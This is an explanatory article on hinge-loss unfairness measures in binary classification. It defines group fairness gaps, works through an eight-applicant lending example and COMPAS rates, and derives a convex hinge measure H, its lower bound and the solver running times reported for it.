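# Hinge-loss unfairness: measuring and limiting group disparities in binary classifiers

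## Scores, decisions and the gaps between groups

Hinge-loss unfairness is a measure of how differently a binary classifier treats two groups. A binary classifier is a rule, usually learned from past records, that puts each case into one of two classes, such as lend or refuse, interview or reject, release or detain. Such a rule can favour men over women, or make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, even when nobody intended it. This is usually checked by comparing counts of the decisions in each group. Hinge-loss unfairness instead uses the hinge loss, which depends on the score behind each decision and so reflects how far a person was from the cut-off as well as which side they fell on. Researchers use it mainly because counts are hard to optimise during training.

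### From features to a score and a decision

Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021) use a common setup in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*. Each person has features X, such as income or the number of missed payments, and a label Y, the correct classification for that person. The label is +1 for the advantageous outcome, such as "would repay the loan", and −1 otherwise. Each person also belongs to one of two groups, A = 0 or A = 1, defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age band.

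A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b

The result is the person's score. The decision is positive if the score is 0 or more and negative otherwise. For example, a lender might use two features, income in tens of thousands and missed payments in the past year, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed no payments scores 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5 and gets the loan. With one missed payment, the applicant scores 0.5 and still gets the loan. With two, the score is −0.5 and the lender refuses.

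Only the sign of the score affects the decision. Its size shows how far the applicant is from a different decision. One more missed payment would not change the outcome for the applicant at 1.5, but it would for the applicant at 0.5. Applicants who score exactly 0 lie on the decision boundary, which is a line through the space of features (a hyperplane when there are many features). The score is proportional to a person's distance from this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) builds a fairness measure on this signed distance. The scale of the score is arbitrary, since doubling the weights and the constant doubles every score without changing any decision. The score is also not a probability, although people often read a high one as a confident yes.

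Conventions differ for a score of exactly 0, which is rare when scores are real-valued. Wang and colleagues treat it as a positive decision but count it as an error whatever the label, while Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, treat it as a negative decision.

A classifier need not use the sensitive group as a feature. Wang and colleagues consider only classifiers that do not, because they assume that the decision maker knows the group for the training data but not for new applicants. Leaving the group out does not ensure equal results across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to "redundant encodings", which are other features that can predict the group. A classifier that uses those features can still treat the groups differently.

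### Eight applicants and four gaps

Suppose eight people apply for a loan, four from each group. In each group, two would repay (label +1) and two would default (label −1).

| Group | Label | Score | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.5 | approve | correct |
| 1 | +1 | 0.5 | approve | correct |
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | refuse | correct |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | approve | false positive |
| 0 | +1 | 0.5 | approve | correct |
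| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | refuse | false negative |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | refuse | correct |
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 | refuse | correct |

Four comparisons between the groups are common. Each is a true gap, meaning that it is calculated from the final decisions, not the scores. In the formulas, P is a probability, which for a finite list of people is a proportion. The inner bar means "given", and the outer bars mean the absolute value of the difference.

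Demographic parity gap = |P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 1) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 0)|

One group may complain that it gets fewer loans, whatever the reason. The lender approves three of the four applicants in group 1 and one of the four in group 0, so the gap in approval rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Some users instead divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives about 0.33, and compare it with the 0.8 threshold of the "four-fifths rule" in US federal employment law. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, warns that the rule has no validity outside that law.

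This gap doesn't depend on the labels, so it suits cases where the labels may be unreliable. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, give the examples of recruiting and loan approvals, where the records may reflect earlier decision makers' biases. When the labels are sound, ignoring them is a weakness. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can reach a gap of zero by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate. They add that even a classifier with no errors has a gap if the groups repay at different rates. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that accepts exactly half of each of three groups, so its gap is zero. Its decisions are all correct in one group, but only a quarter are correct in another,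 where it accepts two undeserving people and rejects the only deserving one.

Among the eight applicants, the lender could close the gap by approving two more people from group 0, either the two who score −0.5 or one of them and the applicant who scores −2.5. The second option passes over a better candidate for a worse one from the same group, which Favier and Calders (2024) call cherry-picking in *Cherry on the Cake*. They prove that for a wide range of fairness constraints, optimisation can force a model to do this even when its designers have no ill intent.

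Equal opportunity gap = |P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 0, Y = 1)|

This is the difference in true positive rates between the groups. Applicants who would have repaid can complain of unfairness if the lender rejects them more often in one group than in the other. In group 1 both good payers get a loan and in group 0 only one of the two does, so the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. False positives don't affect the gap. Ignoring them may be harmless in lending, but *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a system that predicts which employees to fire. A false positive there is the dismissal of someone who was doing the job well, so this measure would miss the main harm.

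The equalised-odds gaps are the equal opportunity gap together with the difference in false positive rates:

False positive rate gap = |P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 1, Y = −1) − P(f(X) ≥ 0 | A = 0, Y = −1)|

Equalised odds also requires that people with the same negative label fare equally well in each group. One of the two applicants in group 1 who would default gets a loan, but neither of the two in group 0 does. The false positive rates are therefore 0.5 and 0, a gap of 0.5, which is also the gap in true positive rates. Fairlearn and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) report the larger of the two gaps as a single number. A classifier that makes no errors has equalised-odds gaps of zero, which is one reason Hardt and colleagues prefer this criterion to demographic parity. Song and colleagues use the abbreviation EO for equal opportunity, but other papers use it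 for equalised odds.

Error-rate gap = |P(decision ≠ Y | A = 1) − P(decision ≠ Y | A = 0)|

A gap in error rates means that the system works less well for one group than another, as when facial recognition fails more often for people with darker skin. The classifier makes one mistake among the four people in each group, so both error rates are 0.25 and the gap is 0.

### Equal error rates, opposite errors

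By the last measure the lender's classifier is perfectly even-handed, and by the other three it is badly skewed. The reason is that a group's error rate mixes two kinds of mistake:

error rate = (share of positives) × (1 − true positive rate) + (share of negatives) × (false positive rate)

For group 1 this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5, and for group 0 it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0. Both totals are 0.25, but the mistakes in group 1 are loans to people who will default, and the mistakes in group 0 are denials to people who would have repaid. *Treatment equality*, a criterion in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), addresses this imbalance by requiring the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same in each group.

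The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. The positive decision here is the label "higher risk", so it harms the person who gets it. The published counts give these rates:

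| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% | 24 |
| Labelled higher risk, among those with a new arrest | 72.0% | 52.3% | 20 |
| Labelled higher risk, among those without one | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21 |
| Wrong label, all defendants | 36.2% | 33.0% | 3 |

The tool wrongly flagged Black defendants about twice as often as white ones, and it missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. The ratio of false negatives to false positives is about 0.7 for Black defendants and 1.3 for white defendants. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would see a small difference between the groups and miss the larger ones in the rows above.

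Zafar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the same data and found the same pattern as in the commercial software. The regression's false positive rates were 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 0.31 and 0.61. Weighted by each group's rate of reoffending, these give overall error rates of about 33% and 34%. The paper also uses two artificial datasets. In the first, one group has more false positives and fewer false negatives than the other, and the error rates implied by the published figures differ by only about 0.015. In the second, one group has more of both, and the error rates differ by about 0.2. The error-rate gap therefore reveals a disparity when one group is harder to classify all round, but it can miss one when a classifier leans towards yes for one group and towards no for the other.

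Whether unequal false positive rates amount to bias is still in dispute. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) report two objections from ProPublica's critics. The first is that the comparison ignores how common reoffending is in each group. In ProPublica's counts, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that arrests are not crimes, and that reliable figures exist only for arrests. If policing is uneven, the label Y is skewed, and so is every gap that depends on Y. The demographic parity gap avoids this problem, but only by ignoring the label altogether. The second objection is that failing to identify people who go on to reoffend matters too. This is an argument for looking at both equalised-odds gaps, and on COMPAS both are large.

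Groups with equal true and false positive rates can still have different overall error rates. Equalised odds makes accuracy equal across groups only within each label, although Hardt and colleagues write that it makes accuracy equally high in all groups. If two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 in a group with 80% positives and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26 in a group with 20% positives.

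### The hinge loss

A loss is a number that says how bad a classifier's output is for one person. Every rate above is an average of a loss, or of something like it, that takes only the values 0 and 1. For errors this is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. The hinge loss uses the score:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − Y f(x))

The product Y f(x) is positive when the decision is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side and at least 1 from the threshold. Otherwise it rises in a straight line. For a person whose label is +1, the two losses compare as follows:

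| Score | Decision | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | correct | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | wrong | 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 | wrong | 1 | 3 |

For an applicant who would repay, a score of 0.5 gives the right decision, but the hinge loss is still above zero because the score is too close to the threshold. If the score drops from −0.5 to −2, the hinge loss doubles while the 0-1 loss stays the same. The signs are reversed for a negative label, so the applicant in group 1 who would default and scores 0.5 has a hinge loss of 1.5, the same as the applicant in group 0 who would repay and scores −0.5.

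The hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a group's average hinge loss is never below its error rate. The average can be far above the error rate because the hinge loss has no upper limit. For example, one positive scored at −10 adds 11 to the total, more than seven positives scored at −0.5 add together. The hinge loss is also convex, meaning a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Song and colleagues describe the 0-1 loss as discontinuous and non-convex, and a function that replaces it in training is called a surrogate. The support vector machine, a long-established type of classifier, is based on minimising the average hinge loss. Hinge versions of the gaps apply the hinge loss to each group separately.

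## Computing hinge-loss unfairness step by step

At least three different quantities go by the name of hinge-loss unfairness, and they can give very different numbers for the same classifier. Each is the counterpart of a different true gap. For the lender's eight applicants, the values are:

| Hinge quantity | Value | True counterpart | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge-loss gap | 0.125 | Error-rate gap | 0 |
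| Hinge demographic parity gap | 0.75 | Demographic parity gap | 0.5 |
| Hinge unfairness measure, H | 2.0 | Equal opportunity gap | 0.5 |

All three rest on the same substitution. A true rate is the average of an indicator, a function that is 1 when a condition holds, such as approval, and 0 otherwise. The hinge quantities replace the indicator with a function of the score. Write (z)+ for max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. Then:

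- for an approval (f ≥ 0), the replacement is (1 + f)+
- for a refusal (f < 0), the replacement is (1 − f)+

For a mistake, the replacement is (1 + f)+ for negatives and (1 − f)+ for positives, which is the hinge loss. These are the values for the eight applicants:

| Group | Label | Score f | (1 + f)+ | (1 − f)+ | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
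| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

### The hinge-loss gap

Hinge-loss gap = |average hinge loss in group 1 − average hinge loss in group 0|

The losses in group 1 are 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.5, and average 0.5. The losses in group 0 are 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and average 0.625. The gap is 0.125, even though the lender makes one mistake in each group. Each mistake adds a loss of 1.5, so the gap comes entirely from the correct decisions. Group 0 has two correct decisions with scores less than 1 from the threshold, compared with one in group 1.

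The hinge-loss gap also depends on the size of a mistake. Suppose the applicant in group 1 who gets a loan and would default had scored 2.5 instead of 0.5. The lender would still approve the loan, and every true gap would stay the same. But that applicant's loss would rise to 3.5, raising the group's average to 1.0. The hinge-loss gap would triple to 0.375, and group 1 would now have the higher loss.

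Like the error-rate gap, the hinge-loss gap has the weakness that it mixes the two kinds of mistake. Among applicants who would repay, the average hinge loss is 0.25 in group 1 and 1.0 in group 0. Among those who would default, it is 0.75 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0. These differences of 0.75 and 0.5 have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel in the overall gap of 0.125.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, avoid the cancelling by comparing average losses between groups among positives only. Their definition works with any loss. Here it gives 0.5 with the 0-1 loss, which is the equal opportunity gap, and 0.75 with the hinge loss. They add that making the same comparison for both labels would generalise equalised odds.

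Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, define a general version of the hinge-loss gap. They call a classifier perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss under the user's chosen loss function. This means equal error rates under the 0-1 loss and a hinge-loss gap of zero under the hinge loss. They measure unfairness by the spread of the groups' average losses, for example their standard deviation. For two groups, they give the standard deviation as half the absolute difference between the average losses, which would be 0.0625 for the lender.

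The factor of a half is correct only when the groups are the same size. If one group makes up 10% of the population, the factor is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. A limit of 0.05 on the standard deviation then allows a gap of about 0.17 instead of 0.1, so the rule is looser when one group is a small minority. In their experiments, Williamson and Menon use the squared hinge loss, which gives more weight to badly wrong scores.

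Another variant compares each group with the whole population rather than the other group. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, take the largest such difference after weighting each group. The average hinge loss of all eight applicants is 0.5625, and each group differs from it by 0.0625. If the groups were unequal in size, the smaller one would be further from the population average, because the larger one counts more toward that average. The paper's results on estimating the measure from a sample assume a loss between 0 and 1, so the hinge loss would need to be capped first.

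A "group loss" need not involve scores. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) also subtracts one group's average loss from the other's, but its loss assigns a fixed cost to each combination of decision and label, so the measure is a true gap, weighted by costs.

### The hinge demographic parity gap

Hinge demographic parity gap = |average of (1 + f)+ in group 1 − average of (1 + f)+ in group 0|

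Like the true demographic parity gap, this formula ignores the labels. The values in group 1 are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which average 1.375. The values in group 0 are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.625. The difference between the averages is 0.75, and the true gap is 0.5.

Neither average is an approval rate, and group 1's average is above 1. The three approved applicants in group 1 add 5.5 to the group's total, whereas counting approvals would add 3. In group 0, the two applicants who score −0.5 add 0.5 each, even though the lender refuses both.

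The answer also depends on which decision the formula counts. The true gap in approval rates always equals the gap in refusal rates, because the two rates in each group add up to 1. The hinge versions of these gaps can differ. With (1 − f)+, the stand-in for a refusal, the averages are 0.875 in group 1 and 1.75 in group 0, so the gap is 0.875 instead of 0.75. Two people auditing the same classifier can therefore report different figures for what sounds like the same measure.

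Each hinge average is at least as large as the rate it replaces, but the difference between two hinge averages can be larger or smaller than the true gap. If the one approved applicant in group 0 had scored 3.5 instead of 0.5, the average for group 0 would also be 1.375, so the hinge gap would be 0 even though the true gap would still be 0.5.

Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*, use both this measure and the hinge-loss gap. They mainly study a side effect of fairness constraints, similar to cherry-picking, in which two people in the same group swap places. To train classifiers with similar outcomes across groups, they start from the demographic parity gap, which they call disparate impact (DI), and the error-rate gap (ME). They then replace the indicator with the hinge function (1 + z)+, which gives Hinge-DI (the hinge demographic parity gap) and Hinge-ME (the hinge-loss gap).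 Their results tables give the true DI and ME of the finished classifiers, not the hinge values.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2018), one of the papers they cite for this substitution, handles the subtraction differently. It splits the limit on the demographic parity gap into two constraints and replaces the indicator with a convex function in one and a concave function in the other, which makes the whole problem convex.

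Hinge-loss unfairness is different from the similarly named "fairness-aware hinge loss" of Song and colleagues, which applies the hinge to accuracy and uses a linear function of the score for fairness.

### Deriving the hinge unfairness measure H

Wang and colleagues take another route for the equal opportunity gap: they rewrite it as a sum before bringing in the hinge. Let TPR1 and TPR0 be the true positive rates of the two groups. The absolute value of a difference is the larger of the two ways of subtracting:

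equal opportunity gap = max(TPR1 − TPR0, TPR0 − TPR1)

Every positive in group 0 is either approved or refused, so TPR0 is 1 minus the share refused. Substituting this into the first difference gives

TPR1 − TPR0 = P(f ≥ 0 | A = 1, Y = 1) + P(f < 0 | A = 0, Y = 1) − 1

The second difference has the same form with the groups swapped. For the lender, the first difference is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the second is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The gap is the larger of the two, 0.5.

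The last step puts a hinge in place of each indicator. Because the hinge loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, (1 + f)+ is never smaller than the indicator for approval, and (1 − f)+ is never smaller than the indicator for refusal. With E for an average, the result is:

H = max(H₁, H₀), where

H₁ = E[(1 + f)+ | A = 1, Y = 1] + E[(1 − f)+ | A = 0, Y = 1] − 1

H₀ = E[(1 + f)+ | A = 0, Y = 1] + E[(1 − f)+ | A = 1, Y = 1] − 1

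H₁ stands in for the amount by which the classifier favours group 1, and H₀ for the amount by which it favours group 0. Only the four applicants who would repay enter the calculation:

| Part | Approval term | Refusal term | Total after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | (2.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.0, group 1 | (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.0, group 0 | 2.0 |
| H₀ | (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.0, group 0 | (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25, group 1 | 0.25 |

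H is therefore 2.0, four times the true gap of 0.5. The approval term accounts for 1.0 of the excess, since it is 2.0 while the true rate is 1. The refusal term accounts for the other 0.5.

Rewriting the gap as a sum, instead of subtracting one hinge average from another, ensures that H is never smaller than the true gap, because each replacement can only raise the sum. It also makes H convex, and so easier to use in training.

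Replacing Y = 1 with Y = −1 throughout the same steps gives a second measure, for false positive rates, which uses only the applicants who would default. For the lender, its two parts are 0.75 + 2.5 − 1 = 2.25 and 0.25 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.75, so its value is 2.25. The actual gap in false positive rates is 0.5. A hinge version of equalised odds uses both measures, here 2.0 and 2.25, each with its own limit. Wang and colleagues define only the measure for Y = 1.

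Dropping the condition on Y gives a version for demographic parity. Its value for the lender is 1.375 + 1.75 − 1 = 2.125, while the version that subtracts gives 0.75. Both replace the indicators in the same true gap of 0.5 with hinges, so a hinge value is hard to interpret without its formula.

### Why H is never below 1

Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Wang and colleagues states that H is at least 1 for every linear classifier and every set of data. The proof is short. Since (z)+ is never smaller than z, removing the hinges from H₁ can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Let m1 and m0 be the mean scores of the positives in groups 1 and 0. Then

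H₁ ≥ (1 + m1) + (1 − m0) − 1 = 1 + (m1 − m0)

H₀ ≥ (1 + m0) + (1 − m1) − 1 = 1 + (m0 − m1)

One of the two differences in brackets is zero or positive, and H is the larger of H₁ and H₀. Therefore

H ≥ 1 + |m1 − m0| ≥ 1

A classifier that gives everyone a score of 0 reaches the minimum, since both parts are then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

The proposition undermines H as a guarantee. H is an upper bound on the equal opportunity gap, but a gap between two rates can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.1 or 2.0 rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues say only that H "does not provide a tight upper bound", which understates the problem. Subtracting 1 from H doesn't fix the bound, because small scores can bring H close to 1 whatever the decisions are.

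A tolerance for H therefore means something different from a tolerance for a true gap. No classifier can satisfy a tolerance below 1. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.1 in their tests on real data. By the inequality above, this ensures that the mean scores of the positives differ by at most 0.1 between the groups, but the true positive rates can still differ by more.

The same paper contains another measure that gives a useful bound on the gap. It keeps the counts but moves the threshold for one of the two rates from 0 to −ε, slightly below 0. The result is never smaller than the true gap and approaches it as ε shrinks. For the lender, ε = 0.1 gives 0.5, which is the true gap. However, training with this measure takes far longer on large datasets because it still counts decisions.

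### When H is just a difference in mean scores

If every positive has a score between −1 and 1, then 1 + f and 1 − f are never negative. The hinges change nothing, and the inequalities in the proof become equalities:

H = 1 + |m1 − m0|

For example, if the positives score 0.8 and 0.4 in group 1, and 0.2 and −0.2 in group 0, the group means are 0.6 and 0. H₁ is 1.6 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.6, H₀ is 1.0 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, and H is 1.6.

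The formula also holds for the lender's applicants, although one of them scores 1.5. The mean scores among positives are 1.0 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so H is 1 + 1.0 = 2.0. The formula still holds because the applicant who scores 1.5 is in the group with the higher mean, where the larger part, H₁, uses 1 + f. The hinge affects H₁ only if someone in the higher-scoring group scores below −1 or someone in the lower-scoring group scores above 1.

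When all the positives' scores lie between −1 and 1, H is equivalent to an older and simpler measure, the gap in the positives' average linear loss. Donini and colleagues use this loss, (1 − Y f)/2, in their fairness constraint and keep the hinge loss for accuracy. The linear gap is half the difference in the positives' mean scores, so it is 0.5 for the lender. Within this range, H is 1 plus twice the linear gap, so limiting H to 1.1 is the same as limiting the linear gap to 0.05. The two constraints differ only when some scores lie outside the range.

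Donini and colleagues also show how to get an upper bound on the true gap from the linear one. For each group, they take the absolute difference between the average score of its positives and the average of their decisions, coded as +1 and −1. Half the sum of the two groups' differences is the correction, which is added to the linear gap to give the bound. For the lender, the average decisions are 1 and 0, the same as the mean scores, so the correction is 0 and the bound is 0.5. But calculating the correction requires knowing the decisions, which are enough to calculate the true gap directly.

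Scores outside the range −1 to 1 can make H large even when the classifier treats the groups identically. If every positive in both groups scores 2, the lender approves them all, and the true gap and the difference in mean scores are both 0. Yet H₁ and H₀ are both 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so H is the same as for the original eight applicants, where the true gap was 0.5. In general, when the positives in the two groups have the same distribution of scores, H equals the average of max(1, |f|). H reaches its minimum of 1 only if the mean scores are equal and every positive's score is between −1 and 1. Limiting H therefore restricts confident scores as well as differences between groups.

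## Why training uses the hinge loss instead of error rates

A lender that wants similar true positive rates in both groups could limit the true gap directly during training, by looking for the most accurate classifier whose equal opportunity gap is at most, say, 0.1. Donini and colleagues call this "a difficult nonconvex nonsmooth problem". Most training methods improve a classifier through many small changes to its weights, and a gap between counts of decisions usually stays the same when the weights change slightly. Hinge functions do change with the weights, which is the main reason for using them. But only some of the hinge measures make the problem convex, and so easy to solve reliably.

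### What goes wrong with a true gap

Suppose the lender adds the same number c to every applicant's score by changing the constant b. Of the four applicants who would repay, the two in group 1 score 1.5 and 0.5 before the change, and the two in group 0 score 0.5 and −0.5.

| c | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | Equal opportunity gap | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
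| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 |

The true gap is 0.5 for every c from −1.5 up to just below 0.5. If the lender starts at c = 0 and tries 0.01 or −0.01, the gap stays the same. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes as each weight changes, is therefore zero. Most training methods rely on the gradient to determine which way to adjust the weights. The error rate has the same problem, which is why people train classifiers with surrogates even when fairness isn't a goal.

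At c = 0.5 the last applicant crosses the threshold and the gap drops at once from 0.5 to 0. With 100 good payers in each group the jumps would usually be 0.01 instead of 0.5, but the gap would still be flat between them. In a continuous population the rates would change smoothly, but Wang and colleagues point out that computing them exactly means integrating over many features at once, which theorists regard as even harder than NP-hard problems.

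The gap is also not convex. It is 0 when the lender approves nobody (c = −2) and 0 when it approves every good payer (c = 1), but 0.5 in between, and a convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. A convex function has a zero gradient only at its lowest value, so a method that keeps moving downhill ends up there. On a non-convex function, the same method can stop at a classifier that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

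In the table, H is lowest where the true gap is 0.5 and higher where the true gap is 0. This happens because H is convex. Any convex substitute would get this case wrong, because a convex function cannot be low at both ends and high in the middle, as the true gap is here.

The last problem is that the set of acceptable classifiers excludes part of its boundary. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lender may use any c below −1.5 or any c of at least 0.5. At exactly −1.5, the best applicant in group 1 scores 0 and gets a loan, so the gap is 0.5. The first range therefore has no largest value. The average hinge loss of the eight applicants keeps falling as c rises towards −1.5, so no classifier in that range is the best. Optimisation software can handle limits of the form "at most", but not "less than". Wang and colleagues conclude that no exact version of the constraint is possible for such software,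 even with yes/no variables, so they use the approximation that moves one threshold slightly, to −ε.

### Counting decisions with yes/no variables

With that approximation, a solver can count decisions directly. The program gives each person a variable t, which must be 1 if the classifier gets that person wrong and can otherwise be 0. A second variable, λ, counts approvals in one group and refusals in the other. Leaving out the allowance that Wang and colleagues make for errors in the data, the program is:

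minimise the average of t, subject to

- ε − Y f(x) ≤ M t, for every person
- f(x) + ε ≤ M λ, for every positive in group 1
- −f(x) ≤ M λ, for every positive in group 0
- average λ in group 1 + average λ in group 0 − 1 ≤ tolerance

The program repeats the last three lines with the groups swapped and a second set of λ variables. M is a large constant, such as 100. If a good payer in group 1 scores 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the second line becomes 0.6 ≤ 100λ. This rules out λ = 0, so λ must be 1 and the program counts the approval. For the lender's eight applicants, the program uses eight t variables and eight λ variables, which can take 65,536 combinations of values.

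To avoid trying every combination, solvers typically start with a relaxed problem, in which each variable can be any number between 0 and 1, and then split it into cases. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, explain that this works well when the relaxed problem is close to the original, but that otherwise the solver has to go through a great many cases. They add that this closeness is often a better predictor of difficulty than the number of variables.

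The relaxed problem is unreliable here. The applicant who scores 0.5 needs only λ = 0.006, so the relaxed problem counts an approval as 0.006 of one. For the lender's classifier, the left side of the fairness limit is about −0.99, although the true gap is 0.5. The relaxed problem would therefore accept this classifier under any tolerance.

The hinge program has the same layout, but λ can be any number from 0 upwards, and the second line becomes 1 + f(x) ≤ λ. The smallest λ that satisfies both conditions is (1 + f)+, the hinge function. Similar changes to the other lines remove the yes/no variables and leave a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even at large sizes.

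### Running times in 2021 and progress since

Wang and colleagues timed both programs in 2021 on a laptop with MOSEK, a commercial solver. These are their average times on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records:

| People | Yes/no program (seconds) | Hinge program (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 13.37 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 35.69 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 93.28 | 0.08 |
| 750 | 346.84 | 0.12 |
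| 1,000 | 769.43 | 0.16 |

At 1,000 people, the hinge program was about 4,800 times faster than the yes/no program. Going from 500 to 1,000 people doubled the hinge program's running time but multiplied the yes/no program's by eight. The pattern was similar on the COMPAS dataset, where the yes/no program took 1,076 seconds for 1,000 people and the hinge program took 0.16 seconds. Adult's full training set has 32,561 people, far more than any size in the table.

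The speed comes from convexity, not from the hinge loss itself. The method of Donini and colleagues, which uses a linear fairness constraint, took 0.43 seconds on the same 1,000 people. But convexity alone doesn't guarantee speed. A fair version of logistic regression took 92 seconds because it requires solving a harder type of convex program.

Integer programming has improved since then. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people at a time under limits based on counts. They used the Gurobi solver with 16 processor cores and a time limit of four hours. They limited false positives in every subgroup that a combination of attributes can define, including 56 million subgroups in one dataset. To make this feasible, the solver finds a candidate classifier, searches for the subgroup that the classifier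 treats worst, and adds a constraint for that subgroup only if the classifier exceeds the limit there. No run needed more than 47 of these constraints.

The finished classifiers kept to the limit almost exactly on the training data. On new data they went slightly over, mostly by less than half of the limit. The limit was looser than its value of 0.01 suggests, because the measure multiplies each subgroup's difference in false positive rate by the subgroup's share of the data. If people with negative labels in a subgroup make up 5% of everyone, that subgroup's false positive rate can differ from the overall rate by up to 20 percentage points.

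This is ten times as many people as in the 2021 tests, but the hardware was stronger and the measure was different. A four-hour limit is also weak evidence of how long a solver needs to find the best classifier and prove it is the best. Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that solvers become about 22% more efficient each year, not counting gains in hardware. At that rate, five years would cut the 769 seconds to about 285, still well over a thousand times the hinge program's time. They consider integer programming limited in scalability and best suited to interpretable models with few parameters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey from July 2026, also calls exact constraints on counts "generally challenging".

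A lender with enough time can now train a linear classifier on a few thousand people by counting errors directly, but it still needs a surrogate such as the hinge loss for much larger datasets or neural networks.

### Which hinge measures are convex

H is convex in the weights. Each score f is a linear function of the weights, so (1 + f)+ and (1 − f)+ are convex in the weights. H combines these functions only by averaging, adding, and taking the larger of two, all of which preserve convexity.

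The hinge-loss gap also uses subtraction, which can make it non-convex. Suppose each group contains one person with label +1. The score is f = wx, where the single feature x is 1 for the person in group 1 and 0 for the person in group 0.

| w | Hinge loss, group 1 | Hinge loss, group 0 | Hinge-loss gap | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The gap is not convex, because its value at w = 1 is 1, while a convex function's value there could be at most 0.5, the average of the gap's values at w = 0 and w = 2.

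The set of classifiers that a tolerance allows can also be non-convex. For example, if group 0 has two people with label +1 and features 3 and 0, and group 1 is the same as before, the hinge-loss gap is 0 at w = 0 and w = 0.5 but 0.125 at w = 0.25. A tolerance of 0.1 allows the first two classifiers but not the third, so a solver moving smoothly from one acceptable classifier to another may pass through unacceptable ones.

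| Measure | Convex? |
|---|---|
| H, for true positive rates | yes |
| H for false positive rates, or for demographic parity | yes |
| Hinge-loss gap | no |
| Hinge demographic parity gap, which subtracts one average from another | no |
| Donini and colleagues' linear gap | yes |

### Keeping the problem convex

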